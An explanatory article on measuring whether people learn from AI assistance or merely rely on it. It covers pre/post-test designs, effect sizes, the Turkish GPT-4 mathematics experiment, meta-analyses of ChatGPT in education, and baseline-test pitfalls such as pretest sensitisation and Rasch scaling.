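# Testing people before and after AI assistance to tell learning from reliance

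## Performance with AI and learning from it

Testing people before and after AI assistance is a way to find out whether they learned anything from using an AI system. Researchers test people without the AI, let some of them work with it for a while, then take it away and test everyone again. They test without the AI because a score earned with help reflects both the person and the tool. A student who writes an essay with a chatbot usually hands in a better essay than she would have written alone, and a radiologist may find more tumours with a program that marks suspicious areas on the scan. Either could get these results without learning anything lasting. *Assisted performance* is how well a person does while the AI is available. *Unassisted performance* is how well a person does with no AI available, under stated rules about other resources such as notes or a textbook.

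People can perform better with AI while learning less. Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with roughly a thousand high-school mathematics students, some of whom practised with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. According to Cardoso-Silva (2026), in *The Wrong Test*, students with unrestricted access to the model scored higher during practice but 17% worse on the exam than students who had never had it. They did not report feeling that they had learned less. Fan and colleagues found that students who used ChatGPT wrote better essays than students who worked alone or with help from a human writing expert, but had no advantage on a knowledge test the same day.

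### Why unassisted skill matters when the AI stays available

The usual reason for testing students without AI, even if they will always have access to it, is that AI makes mistakes and somebody has to notice them. *Looking Beyond the Hype* (Bauer, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models produce probable text, not verified text, so a reader needs to know the subject to judge the output.

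The mathematics experiment gives some idea of what happens without that knowledge. GPT-4 solved only 51% of the practice problems correctly, making logical errors on 42% and arithmetic errors on 8%. Arithmetic errors are easier to catch, so students who were checking the work should have lost fewer marks to them. But both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts, which suggests, as Cardoso-Silva notes, that students were accepting the answers without checking them. Hamsa Bastani, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, worried that people who rely on such tools will not build the skills they need to use them well.

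GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models get far more school mathematics right. That weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, accept that if an AI became nearly perfect in nearly all circumstances, people might not need to keep up the skill. They doubt that medicine will get there soon, because a new virus can bring symptoms that appear in no training data, and systems can go offline or carry biases from their training data. So the disagreement is about how close to perfect the AI is on each particular task, and for many tasks nobody yet knows.

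### The three-phase design

To separate the person's contribution from the tool's, researchers use a three-phase design. Everyone first takes an unassisted *baseline test* (many papers say "pre-test"). In the *exposure phase*, one group works with the AI and a comparison group does something else, often the same tasks without it. Finally, everyone takes another unassisted test, called a *post-test* if it follows immediately and a *delayed test* if it comes days or months later.

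In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 132 participants logic puzzles that involved putting six objects into the one order that satisfied a list of clues. Everyone worked alone for about the first eight minutes. For the next twenty, a control group continued alone, while the other participants could ask an AI to reveal the correct positions of some objects for a small deduction of points. The AI would reveal one object per puzzle to one group and three to another. Everyone then worked alone again, as in the first phase. The AI was a simulation that always gave correct positions, so that the researchers could vary how much it revealed without also varying how far people could trust it.

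People's scores were the number of objects they placed correctly per minute. Those who could see three positions did better than the control group while they had the help, and no differently after it was removed. Those who could see only one position did no better than the control group while they had the help, and somewhat worse afterwards. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the groups had only 42 to 47 people each, so the experiment is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a settled finding.

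The study by Wu and colleagues also shows why a comparison group is needed. Across all participants, the median rate rose from 1.89 correct placements a minute in the first phase to 3.35 in the last. People who never had the AI also improved a great deal, because the puzzles get easier with practice. If Wu and colleagues had tested only the people with AI, they would have seen a large rise and might have attributed it to the AI. Bauer and colleagues make the general point that before-and-after scores from a single group can reveal a change, but not whether it came from something else, such as extra teaching or fatigue, or how another form of instruction would have done.

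A comparison group is useful only if it resembles the AI group. When people choose for themselves whether to use AI, the AI group may contain more motivated or more struggling people, and any later difference in scores may have existed from the start. Wu and colleagues assigned people at random, which leaves no systematic difference between the groups at the start. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow. The baseline test partly checks for them, and in this experiment the groups' starting rates did not differ significantly.

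Different experiments use different tests, and a four-point gain on one exam may be trivial on another. Researchers therefore convert results into standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how spread out scores are. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the SD gives an effect size:

effect size = (average of AI group − average of comparison group) / SD

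If exam scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points, a gain of 4 points is 0.40 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 SD puts the average member of the AI group above about 66% of the comparison group, and an effect of 1 SD puts them above about 84%.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) compare assisted and unassisted results from an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues with beginners learning to program. During training, access to an AI raised performance by 1.67 standard deviations (SD), which would put the average learner with AI above about 95% of those without it. If that measured learning, it would be one of the largest gains in the literature. But on the unassisted post-test, the AI group scored 61.3% and the others 62.9%, a difference of −0.05 SD. A week later, the AI group was ahead by 0.41 SD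 on a test of modifying code, though this difference was only marginally significant.

Some studies do find gains on unassisted tests, though. Huang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 187 dental students at Wuhan University to a week of operative skills training with either instructional videos alone or videos plus ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group then scored 0.67 SD higher than the video-only group on a virtual-reality skill test taken without the chatbot. In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, guided use of AI raised unassisted scores by 0.86 SD, while unguided use raised them by only 0.09 SD. Some ways of using AI do seem to help people learn, but assisted scores are a poor guide to which ones.

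### Where the distinction comes from

Psychologists were separating learning from performance long before AI. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every time, one group never did, and a third group found food only from day 11. Until then the third group made as many errors as the group that never found food. Once food appeared, its errors dropped almost at once to the level of the group that had always found food, because these rats had already learned the maze but had had no reason to show it.

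*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) opens with this experiment and reviews several decades of such results. It defines learning as relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support long-term memory and transfer (using what one learned on problems unlike those practised). Performance refers to the temporary ups and downs that a teacher can observe during practice or just after it.

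The rats had learned more than they showed. With AI, the worry is that people have learned less than they show, and research on movement skills has many examples of this. A trainer who physically guides a learner's arm cuts errors during training, yet on the whole people who practise unguided keep the skill better. Similarly, telling learners after each attempt how far they missed the target improves their scores while the feedback lasts, but those scores cannot be used to tell how much of the improvement depends on the feedback. Some experimenters therefore withheld the feedback from everyone before the final test, which is equivalent to withdrawing the AI. Most of the feedback studies that Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed in 1984 had no such test.

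Memory research has found a similar gap between immediate performance and lasting learning. Wheeler, Ewers and Buonanno had one group study a list of 40 words five times, while another studied it once and then tried four times to recall it. Five minutes later, the group that only studied recalled many more words. A week later, that group recalled fewer, having lost about 75% of what it had first recalled, compared with about 30% for the group that had practised recalling.

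Learners tend to misjudge which kinds of practice help them learn. When British postal workers learned a new keyboard system, those who spread out their practice retained more but were less satisfied with the training, because they could see themselves falling behind colleagues who practised in long blocks. Soderstrom and Bjork cite a survey in which 93% of students picked massed study over spaced study as the better way to learn, although hundreds of experiments have found the opposite. Asking AI users whether they have learned anything is therefore a weak substitute for testing them.

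The terms for this distinction as it applies to technology came from education research. Salomon introduced it in *Studying the flute and the orchestra* (1990), and *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) gave it the form that people still cite. Effects *with* a technology are what people achieve while working in partnership with it. Effects *of* a technology are what stays with them when they work without it, a "cognitive residue". Salomon illustrated the difference with a metronome in *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*. A pianist may keep better time while it ticks without having a better sense of rhythm afterwards. Salomon and colleagues did not treat effects with a tool as inferior. They asked whether intelligence belongs to the individual at all or to the person and machine jointly, and they thought both kinds of effect depended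 on how mindfully the person engaged.

The newer term "assisted performance" closely matches the older "effects *with*". Macnamara and colleagues also connect AI to Tolman and Honzik's rat experiments. They imagine randomly assigning learners to practise with or without a strong AI, then withholding it. They expect the reverse of Tolman and Honzik's result, with learners who use the AI scoring highly during practice and the limits of their learning staying hidden until the AI is removed.

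### How often studies of AI skip the step

Many studies of AI in education do not end with an unassisted test. The best-known summary of the early evidence is *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (Deng and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 62 studies. It gives an overall effect of 0.70 SD (as Hedges' *g*, an effect size corrected for small samples), which would place the average student with ChatGPT above roughly three quarters of the students without it. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) remark in *Color Me Confounded* that, at face value, effects of this size would make a general-purpose chatbot more effective than tutoring software built only for teaching.

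Part of the explanation may be that some tests let students use AI. According to Cardoso-Silva, Deng and colleagues flagged this problem in their own data. Of the 51 studies behind their estimate for academic performance, 9 let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether students could, and 9 clearly prohibited it. Only those last 9 definitely measured what students could do on their own.

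Lawson and colleagues coded the same literature themselves, with two people reading every article. Of 63 comparisons from the 62 studies, 48 tested students directly instead of relying on measures such as students' own opinion of their progress. In 7 of the 48, the ChatGPT group had ChatGPT during the test. In one of these, by Moneus and Al-Wasy, the ChatGPT group used it to translate a text while the control group translated by hand. That left 41 comparisons that the coders accepted as true direct measures of learning. This count is probably too high, because they excluded tests where they found ChatGPT in use but did not require a paper to state that it was forbidden. Many of the 33 studies that gave no information on this could be among the 41.

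When the ChatGPT group takes a test with the tool, its score reflects both what the students learned and the help they get during the test. A pooled average that counts these scores as learning therefore overstates it. Lawson and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam, where people expect higher marks but don't take them as proof that students know more. Cardoso-Silva cites the same objection from Yan and colleagues (2025) in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, that the positive results may reflect the quality of ChatGPT's output and not anything the students learned. Bauer and colleagues allow that better work during a supported task can hint at early learning, but they don't consider it sufficient evidence unless the improvement persists after the support is removed. They also blame the people who write the syntheses for lenient inclusion criteria, since a pooled average cannot be sounder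 than the studies in it.

How much of the 0.70 comes from this is unclear. Of the 41 comparisons that survived the recoding, 27 still favoured ChatGPT significantly and 2 favoured the control group, so throwing out the known assisted tests does not make the positive result vanish. Those comparisons have other troubles, chiefly in what the control groups were doing. Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, audited some of Deng and colleagues' studies against three minimum conditions: a precise description of the treatment, a clear account of the control group's activities, and an outcome that validly indicates learning. Only a small minority met all three, and the auditors concluded that the pooled effect might overstate or understate the benefit. (Weidlich also worked on the recoding, so the two critiques are not wholly independent.)

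In a second meta-analysis, Wang and Fan (2025) estimated that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.87 SD and recommended its wide use in schools. Lawson and colleagues coded 46 of the comparisons and found 8 in which the ChatGPT group had used the tool during the test. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's meta-analysis on April 22, 2026, over discrepancies that made the editors lose confidence in its results.

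## What the before, during and after scores can show

Even a study that ends with an unassisted test produces several different numbers, and it is easy to mistake one for another. Take an invented example. Two groups of students sit a test marked out of 100. One group then practises with an AI while the other practises the same problems alone. Afterwards both groups sit a second test, just as hard as the first, without AI. Their average scores are:

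| | Before (no AI) | During practice | After (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 50 | 85 (with AI) | 55 |
| Comparison group | 50 | 60 (no AI) | 62 |

In the formulas below, A is the AI group's average score and C is the comparison group's. The subscripts 1, 2 and 3 mean before, during and after, so A₂ is 85 and C₃ is 62.

### The six quantities

The *within-person gain* is the change in a person's unassisted score between the baseline test and a later one. For the AI group as a whole, the average is:

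within-person gain = A₃ − A₁ = 55 − 50 = 5

An average gain can hide people who got worse. If half the group gained 20 points and the other half lost 10, the average gain would be 5 points.

The *removal drop* is the fall from the assisted score to the next unassisted one:

removal drop = A₂ − A₃ = 85 − 55 = 30

The 30-point drop depends heavily on how good the AI is. With a perfect AI, the students might have scored 100 during practice and dropped 45 points afterwards, while knowing exactly as much as they do now. The drop also grows if the practice problems are easier than the test.

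The *availability effect* is the difference the AI makes at one moment, for people with the same history. The table does not contain it, because everyone in the AI group had the AI during practice and nobody had it afterwards. To measure it, researchers have to add a step. Once practice is over, they give the AI group some new problems and let chance decide who may use the AI on them:

availability effect = average score with the AI on − average score with the AI off

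Suppose the students with the AI score 80 on the new problems and those without it score 55. The availability effect is then 25 points, 5 less than the removal drop. The other 5 points of the drop come from something other than losing the AI, perhaps because the new problems were a little harder than the practice ones.

The *learning effect* compares the two groups on the later unassisted test:

learning effect = A₃ − C₃ = 55 − 62 = −7

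If people were assigned to the groups at random, the comparison group's score of 62 is a fair estimate of what the AI group would have scored after practising alone.

A *learning shortfall* exists when the AI group improved less than the comparison group:

learning shortfall = (C₃ − C₁) − (A₃ − A₁) = 12 − 5 = 7

Here it equals the learning effect with the sign reversed, because both groups started at 50. When groups start at different levels, the two measures can lead to different conclusions.

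*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability that a person already had. The place to look for it is a fall below the baseline:

fall below baseline = A₁ − A₃ = 50 − 55 = −5

The result is negative because the AI group ended above its starting point, so there is no sign of deskilling. If the group had ended at 44, it would have fallen 6 points. Deskilling could explain that drop, but so could a harder second test, which should have lowered the comparison group's scores too.

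The students scored 5 points higher than before they used the AI, though some of that gain may come from having already sat a similar test. They still need the tool to score 80, since they score 55 without it. They finished 7 points below where practising alone would probably have put them, so using the AI probably reduced how much they learned, but it did not leave them worse than before. A newspaper could truthfully report that the students improved by 10%, that their scores fell by 31% when they lost the AI, or that they finished 11% behind classmates who practised alone.

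### Why one group is not enough

Suppose the researchers had tested only the AI group and found 50, 85 and 55. Behavioural researchers have long used a design with this shape, called the *reversal* or *withdrawal* design. They measure some behaviour repeatedly without a treatment, introduce the treatment, and then withdraw it to see whether its effect disappears. They label the phases without treatment A and those with it B, so the basic version is ABA. (These letters have nothing to do with the A and C of the formulas above.)

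*Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* (Dallery, Cassidy and Raiff, 2013) describes a study of this kind with four teenagers with type 1 diabetes, who were supposed to test their blood glucose four times a day. They averaged 1.7 tests a day in the first five days, when they only recorded their tests, 5.7 in the next five, when they earned vouchers for testing as often as recommended, and 3.1 in the last five, after the vouchers stopped.

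Withdrawing the treatment helps to rule out coincidence. Dallery and colleagues give the example of a stop-smoking programme that begins just as cigarette prices rise. If people smoke less, either could be the cause. If they return to their old smoking habits when the programme ends, while cigarettes stay expensive, the price is a poor explanation. One withdrawal may still coincide with something else, and Tanious and Onghena (2019), in *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*, explain that the standards for these studies require at least three changes of phase at which an effect could appear. ABA has two, so ABAB is the shortest design that qualifies.

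This design is hard to use for studying learning because it works best when the effect disappears after the treatment is withdrawn. Dallery and colleagues list it as unsuitable for irreversible behaviour, and learning is supposed to be irreversible, or at least slow to fade. A return to the old level in a smoking study is good evidence that the treatment was working, but in a learning study it means that people learned nothing that lasted. A fall in scores when an AI is withdrawn is therefore reasonable evidence that the AI was raising them, which is roughly the availability effect, but it doesn't show where any remaining improvement came from.

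Tanious and Onghena reanalyse the case of a 35-year-old woman who had poor attention and memory after a brain injury. Her therapists alternated between standard occupational therapy and a new approach, and scored how well she performed tasks each day. Her average scores over the four phases were 30%, 64%, 54% and 86%. Her average rose by more than 30 points both times the therapists introduced the new approach, which is good evidence that it helped while they were using it. But when they withdrew it after the second phase, her average fell only to 54%, well above the 30% she started from. The new approach may have had a lasting effect, or she may have been recovering anyway or getting better at the tasks with daily practice. Scores from one patient cannot separate these explanations.

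The AI group's rise from 50 to 55 has the same problem. The comparison group gained 12 points from practice alone. Without that group, a researcher would have reported a modest success and missed that the AI group gained 7 points less.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) discusses a four-week experiment by Rani and colleagues in which people talked over possible misinformation with an AI. Their judgments improved while they had its help, but their accuracy on new items straight after using it declined from week to week. The experiment can't establish that the AI caused this decline, because no group went through the same four weeks without it. People may have grown tired of judging claims.

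### Two causal quantities and a grid

Trattner, who works on media technology at the University of Bergen, wants studies of AI fact-checking tools to measure separately whether people judge claims better while using a tool and how well they later judge different claims without it. Researchers have mostly studied the first.

The first quantity is the *Epistemic Transfer Effect* (ETE). It is the learning effect with some extra conditions: the test must come after a delay, and people must judge claims that they have not seen before. Written as a formula, it is:

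ETE(c, k) = E[Y_delay(c) − Y_delay(k)]

Here c is practice with the AI, k is the activity it is compared with, and Y is a person's result on a claim, 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one. E is the average over people and claims. Nobody can take the delayed test both after practising with the AI and after practising some other way, so researchers can't observe the difference for a single person and have to compare the averages of randomly assigned groups.

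The second quantity is the *Tool-Removal Cost* (TRC), which Trattner measures soon after practice by randomly switching the AI on or off for each new claim:

TRC(c) = E[Y_probe(c, 1) − Y_probe(c, 0)]

The 1 means that the AI is on and the 0 that it is off. Trattner kept the word "cost" in the name for continuity, but the number measures the effect of having the AI available. Trattner warns that it is not a drop over time, a measure of dependence or evidence that anyone lost a skill. Someone who has never used the tool might also judge claims much better with it.

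An experiment that Trattner helped to run shows how easily a removal drop can pass for an availability effect. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to practise judging health claims in one of three ways. One group saw the AI's verdict first, another saw the evidence first and had to commit to a judgment before seeing the verdict, and a third practised with sources and no AI. In a further round of eight claims, the two AI groups had the AI for the first four and went without it for the last four. The verdict-first group got 88.6% right with the AI and 69.2% without it, while the evidence-first group got 92.1% and 64.3%. The experiment mixed up the order of the claims, but the AI always came first, so tiredness, practice or something people had just picked up from the AI could account for part of the gap. Trattner therefore does not count these gaps as TRC.

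The extra claims needed to measure TRC properly give people more practice, and some people more exposure to the AI, which could raise or lower their delayed scores. Trattner's solution is to randomly choose who takes part in this round and calculate the ETE from those who don't, which requires more participants.

The two quantities combine into a grid:

| | Later unassisted score lower than the comparison group's | Later unassisted score equivalent | Later unassisted score higher |
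|---|---|---|---|
| **AI helps now** | Help now, with a penalty later | "Verification on loan" | Help now, with a gain later |
| **AI makes no real difference now** | Penalty later | No real difference now or later | Gain later |
| **AI makes judgments worse now** | Harm now, with a penalty later | Harm now, no real difference later | Harm now, with a gain later |

"Verification on loan" means that people do better while they have the tool, but afterwards, without it, they do no better than the comparison group, or do worse. The students in the invented example, with an availability effect of 25 and a learning effect of −7, would belong in the top left corner if the study was large enough to rule out chance and their later test came after a delay.

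How a tool is classified depends on what it is compared with. In Trattner's example, people score 70% on a test after practising with an AI, 70% after practising without one and 60% after no extra practice. The AI's availability effect is 20 points. Compared with practice without AI, the ETE is 0, and the tool looks like verification on loan. Compared with no extra practice, the ETE is +10, and it looks like a tool that teaches. Both readings are correct. The AI group learned something, but no more than it would have by practising without AI, so a buyer would want to know which alternative the tool will replace.

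Trattner says that the labels in the grid still need testing to see whether they predict anything useful. The grid does well at keeping people from treating a large benefit today as evidence about later ability, or the reverse.

### When no significant difference means no loss

Placing a tool in the middle column of the grid is the hardest placement to justify, because a researcher has to show that the two groups' later scores are equivalent. Failing to find a statistically significant difference, meaning one so large that chance alone would seldom produce it, does not show this. In a small study, even a serious loss may not be statistically significant.

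Suppose the AI group finishes 1 point behind the comparison group, and the 90% confidence interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 8 points behind to 6 points ahead. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of 8 points, so it would be wrong to report that students lost nothing.

*Equivalence testing* checks whether a difference in scores is small enough not to matter. Researchers decide in advance on an *equivalence margin*, the smallest difference that would matter. They then run two tests, each at the 5% level, one to see whether the data rule out a loss as large as the margin and the other to see whether they rule out a gain as large. Passing both means the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each test leaves 5% at its own end.

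With a margin of 5 points, the interval from −8 to +6 fails, while an interval from −3 to +1 passes. An interval from −4 to −1 also passes, even though it excludes zero, because the AI group learned less by an amount that the researchers had already decided was too small to matter. A generous margin makes almost any tool look harmless, so researchers need to justify the margin and set it before they see the results.

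In Trattner's experiment, 474 of the 552 participants came back after a median of eight days to judge 16 new claims without the AI's answers. The odds ratio between the two AI groups was 0.791, where 1 would mean no difference, with a 95% interval from 0.624 to 1.002. The difference just missed significance (p = 0.052), but the experiment did not show that the groups were equivalent within a margin of 5 percentage points either. Trattner calls such results unresolved and leaves them out of the grid.

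### The mathematics experiment

The best-known experiment on AI and learning took place in about fifty Turkish high-school classes in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) published it as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Their working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the scores behind the headline percentages.

Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics in each of three grades. In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied. Students then worked through practice problems, and finally took an exam without laptops, books or notes. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, and independent graders marked them.

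The classes differed only in the practice part. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. "GPT Base" classes also had a chat window running GPT-4, with a short instruction to help the student solve the problem. "GPT Tutor" classes had the same window with a longer instruction to give hints and never the full answer. This instruction also included the correct solution and common student mistakes. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to the three groups and left honours classes out of the main analysis. The school had already placed students in the other classes at random.

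| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base, compared with control | +13.7 (48% higher) | −5.4 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor, compared with control | +36.1 (127% higher) | −0.4 (not significant) |

The differences take account of students' grades from the previous year, their teacher, who marked the work and a few other things.

The practice gains of 48% and 127% measure how much the tools helped students while they were using them. They are close to availability effects because classes were assigned the AI at random, so the groups had the same history in the first session. They are not exact availability effects because, by the fourth session, some students had already spent three sessions with a chatbot.

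The 17% loss is a learning effect, compared with practising from a textbook. It amounts to about 0.2 SD, and the percentage sounds more dramatic because the exam was hard, so 5.4 points is a large share of an average of only 32. Before they saw the results, Bastani and colleagues had also registered a simpler analysis that compared the groups' averages directly. By that method the loss was 3.5 points, or about 11%. The loss was statistically significant by both methods, so the adjustments change its size but the finding does not depend on them.

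The GPT Base students' lower scores don't show deskilling, because the students took no unassisted test on these topics before practising. The previous year's grades don't measure how much combinatorics or analytic geometry a student knew at the start of a session. The study therefore can't measure how much each student gained, or show whether the GPT Base students knew less at the end of a session than at the start. Most likely they learned something, but less than the control group. The experiment doesn't support the common summary that AI "made students worse at maths".

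The removal drop would have been badly misleading here. Adding the differences to the control group's averages puts GPT Base students at about 42 in practice and 27 on the exam, a drop of 15 points. GPT Tutor students went from about 64 to 32, a drop of about 33. GPT Tutor, which had safeguards, did far less damage than the unrestricted GPT Base. Its students' scores fell more than twice as far only because it had raised them more during practice. The control group's average rose by almost 4 points between practice and exam, though the problems were not the same.

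The guided tutor is unlikely to have caused a large loss compared with the textbook, but a small one can't be ruled out. In the direct comparison, GPT Tutor students scored 0.6 points below the control group, with a 95% interval from 3.0 points below to 1.8 above, or a 90% interval of roughly −2.6 to +1.4. The guided tutor therefore counts as equivalent to the textbook if the margin is 3 points, but not if it is 2. A margin of 3 seems generous, since the unrestricted chatbot's loss, measured in the same way, was 3.5. The guided tutor did better than the unrestricted chatbot by 2.8 points.

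In Trattner's terms, GPT Base looks like help now with a penalty later, and GPT Tutor is probably close to a loan. These terms fit only loosely, because the exam came immediately after practice and Trattner's measure requires a delay.

The messages students sent are some evidence of why the unrestricted chatbot did harm. In the last session, 36% of the GPT Base students' opening messages asked for the answer, and another 26% repeated the question. The most common opening message to GPT Tutor in that session was the student's own attempt at a solution. Bastani and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's mistakes had taught students wrong methods. On practice problems that GPT-4 tended to get wrong through faulty logic, GPT Base students did worse, but they did no worse than expected on the matching exam problems. This suggests that the wrong solutions had not misled them, and it is another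 sign that they were copying answers without checking them. The chatbots also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but that effect had disappeared by the exam.

Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*) that he had not expected the AI to harm learning, and that the guided version used "fairly simple prompt engineering". A better tutor might improve learning rather than just avoid harming it. The experiment took place in a single school when chatbots were new to most students, and it did not follow their skills over a longer period.

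After each exam, the researchers asked students how much they thought they had learned and how well they had done. The GPT Base students had learned less than the control group but hadn't noticed, and they rated their exam performance about as highly as the control group did. The GPT Tutor students rated their exam performance higher than the control group did, although the two groups' scores were practically the same. They also rated the practice session as more useful. The researchers also asked how many minutes of the roughly half-hour exam students would give up to have the AI's help. Compared with the control group, GPT Base students offered about 2 minutes more and GPT Tutor students almost 4 minutes more, which is reasonable given how much the AI had raised their practice scores. Students seem to have judged fairly well what the AI could do for them while they had it, but not how much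 they had learned from it.

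## The test before AI exposure and the calculation of change

The Turkish mathematics experiment could not show how much its students had learned because it had no baseline test. A baseline test takes time, though, and can alter the learning that researchers want to measure, since taking a test is a form of practice.

### What a baseline test is for

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors in preparing people for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Students first took an unassisted test of 27 questions in either mathematics or verbal reasoning, then spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. For the next hour they worked with an AI tutor, talked to a human tutor on a video call or, in the control group, watched videos unrelated to the GRE. Then they took another unassisted test. The analysis covers 2,469 sessions, of which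 human tutors taught only 140.

A baseline test lets researchers check whether the groups started at the same level. In mathematics, they differed slightly. Students with human tutors averaged 45% on the baseline test, compared with 50% for those with AI and 53% for the control group. Northcutt and colleagues had assigned students at random, so these differences arose by chance, as is common in small groups. Comparing only the final scores would have made the human tutors look less effective, because their students started behind.

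Knowing students' starting scores also makes the comparison more precise. Final scores vary widely, largely because some students knew more than others at the start. Adjusting for that difference lets researchers detect the same effect with fewer participants.

Researchers can also use the baseline to decide whom to exclude. Northcutt and colleagues dropped 308 records because the student's baseline score was too low to distinguish from guessing, and 304 because the student had answered more than 24 of the 27 questions correctly and had little room to improve. The tutoring cannot have influenced these exclusions, because the scores came before it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) added a baseline test for this reason in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Their earlier exclusions, based on scores from the exposure phase, had removed far more people from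 the control group than from the AI group.

Finally, a baseline lets researchers compare gains among students who started at different levels. Northcutt and colleagues divided the mathematics students into four bands by starting score. Students in the two lowest bands clearly improved more with AI tutoring than without it, but the result for the top band was inconclusive.

The best time for the first test is before participants know which group they are in. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends collecting all baseline data before random assignment, because data collected afterwards can be biased. For example, a participant who has just learned that she will have an AI may not try as hard on a test without one. Her low starting score would then make her later improvement look larger than it was.

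### How a baseline test can mislead

The control group in the GRE experiment received no tutoring, yet its scores rose by 7.8 percentage points. Students with human tutors improved by 14.9 points, so about half of their improvement would probably have happened without a tutor. The control group must have benefited from reviewing its mistakes, and perhaps also from knowing what to expect the second time. Even wrong answers can help people learn. In the experiments in *Testing before learning* (Mera, Dianova and Marin-Garcia, 2025), people who tried to guess unfamiliar information before studying it remembered it better than people who copied it out.

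If a baseline test teaches both groups equally, the comparison between them is still fair. A problem arises when the test changes how people respond to the treatment. *Pretest-posttest designs and measurement of change* (Dimitrov and Rumrill, 2003) gives the example of a course in job-seeking skills that opens by asking how many applications people have sent in the past month, which might prompt some of them to send more.

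A test before using a chatbot could have a similar effect, by showing people what they don't know and therefore what to ask. In *Struggle First, Prompt Later* (2025), 60 students learned statistics with conversational AI, and those who attempted a test first scored 1.54 SD higher at the end than those who didn't. An effect that size from such a small study is probably an overestimate, and because both groups used AI, the experiment can't show whether a test helps AI users more than other learners. People rarely take a test before using a chatbot at home, so an experiment with a baseline test may make AI look better for learning than it is in ordinary use.

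The test can also be too easy or too hard. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) reports how much human tutors learned from short lessons on teaching techniques. In a lesson on finding out what a student already knows, their average score rose from 0.76 to 0.87 out of 1. In three other lessons, they started between 0.92 and 0.98 and barely improved. Those lessons may have been useless, or the tutors may have already known the material, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores. If a test is so hard that everyone starts near zero, nobody's score can fall much lower, so the test can't detect deskilling.

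Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the later one is harder or easier. And a given number of points does not always represent the same amount of learning. Take two people, one weak and one strong, whose ability improves by exactly the same amount. Researchers often describe ability with the *Rasch model*, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

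chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose that the weak person's ability rises from −1 to 0 and the strong person's from 1 to 2. Their expected scores on an easy test (difficulty −2) and a hard one (difficulty 2) would be:

| | Weak person | Strong person |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 73% to 88% (+15) | 95% to 98% (+3) |
| Hard test | 5% to 12% (+7) | 27% to 50% (+23) |

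The weak person seems to have learned five times as much as the strong person when measured by the easy test, but only a third as much when measured by the hard one. Dimitrov and Rumrill consider this one of the more serious problems with subtracting one raw score from another. It matters for claims that AI helps weaker students most, because an easy test will tend to produce that result whatever the AI does.

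### Ways to limit the damage

The *Solomon four-group design* measures the effect of the baseline test directly. Researchers randomly assign people to four groups. Two groups take the baseline test and two don't, and within each pair one group gets the AI. All four take the later test. Some invented averages show how to read the results:

| Later unassisted score | AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Took the baseline test | 64 | 62 |
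| No baseline test | 55 | 58 |

Among people without AI, taking the baseline test raised later scores by 4 points (62 − 58). With a baseline test, the AI group finished 2 points ahead of the comparison group. Without one, it finished 3 points behind. The difference between those two results, 2 − (−3) = 5 points, is the extent to which the test changed the effect of the AI. A study with only the top row would have reported that AI helps people learn, which here is true only of people who have just sat a test. (Dimitrov and Rumrill's formula for this last step subtracts the second and third groups from the first but omits adding the fourth back.)

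The design needs many participants because the 5-point figure is a difference between two differences. With the same number of people, that figure is twice as uncertain as a simple comparison of AI with no AI, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as many participants. *The Dual Impact of Pretest Sensitisation* (2025), a Solomon study of a science programme for schoolchildren, had only nine pupils in one of its four groups, and the two groups that took the baseline test started at different levels, 9.61 and 7.86.

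Small Solomon studies can also falsely suggest that the first test had no effect. *Disaster Medicine Training for Medical Students in Lebanon* (2026) reports that a test before the course did not affect later scores, because the differences were not significant. But among students who took the course online, those who had not taken the first test averaged 13.5 afterwards, against 12.0 for those who had, and they were still ahead a month later. The gap may be due to chance, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the test had no effect.

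Differences in difficulty between the two tests are easier to deal with. Northcutt and colleagues had experts write two versions of each GRE test, P and Q, and match every question with one of the same type and rated difficulty in the other version. About half of the students took P first and Q second, and the rest did the reverse. If Q were 5 points easier, students who took it second would seem to gain 5 points too many and students who took it first would seem to gain 5 too few, so the errors would cancel.

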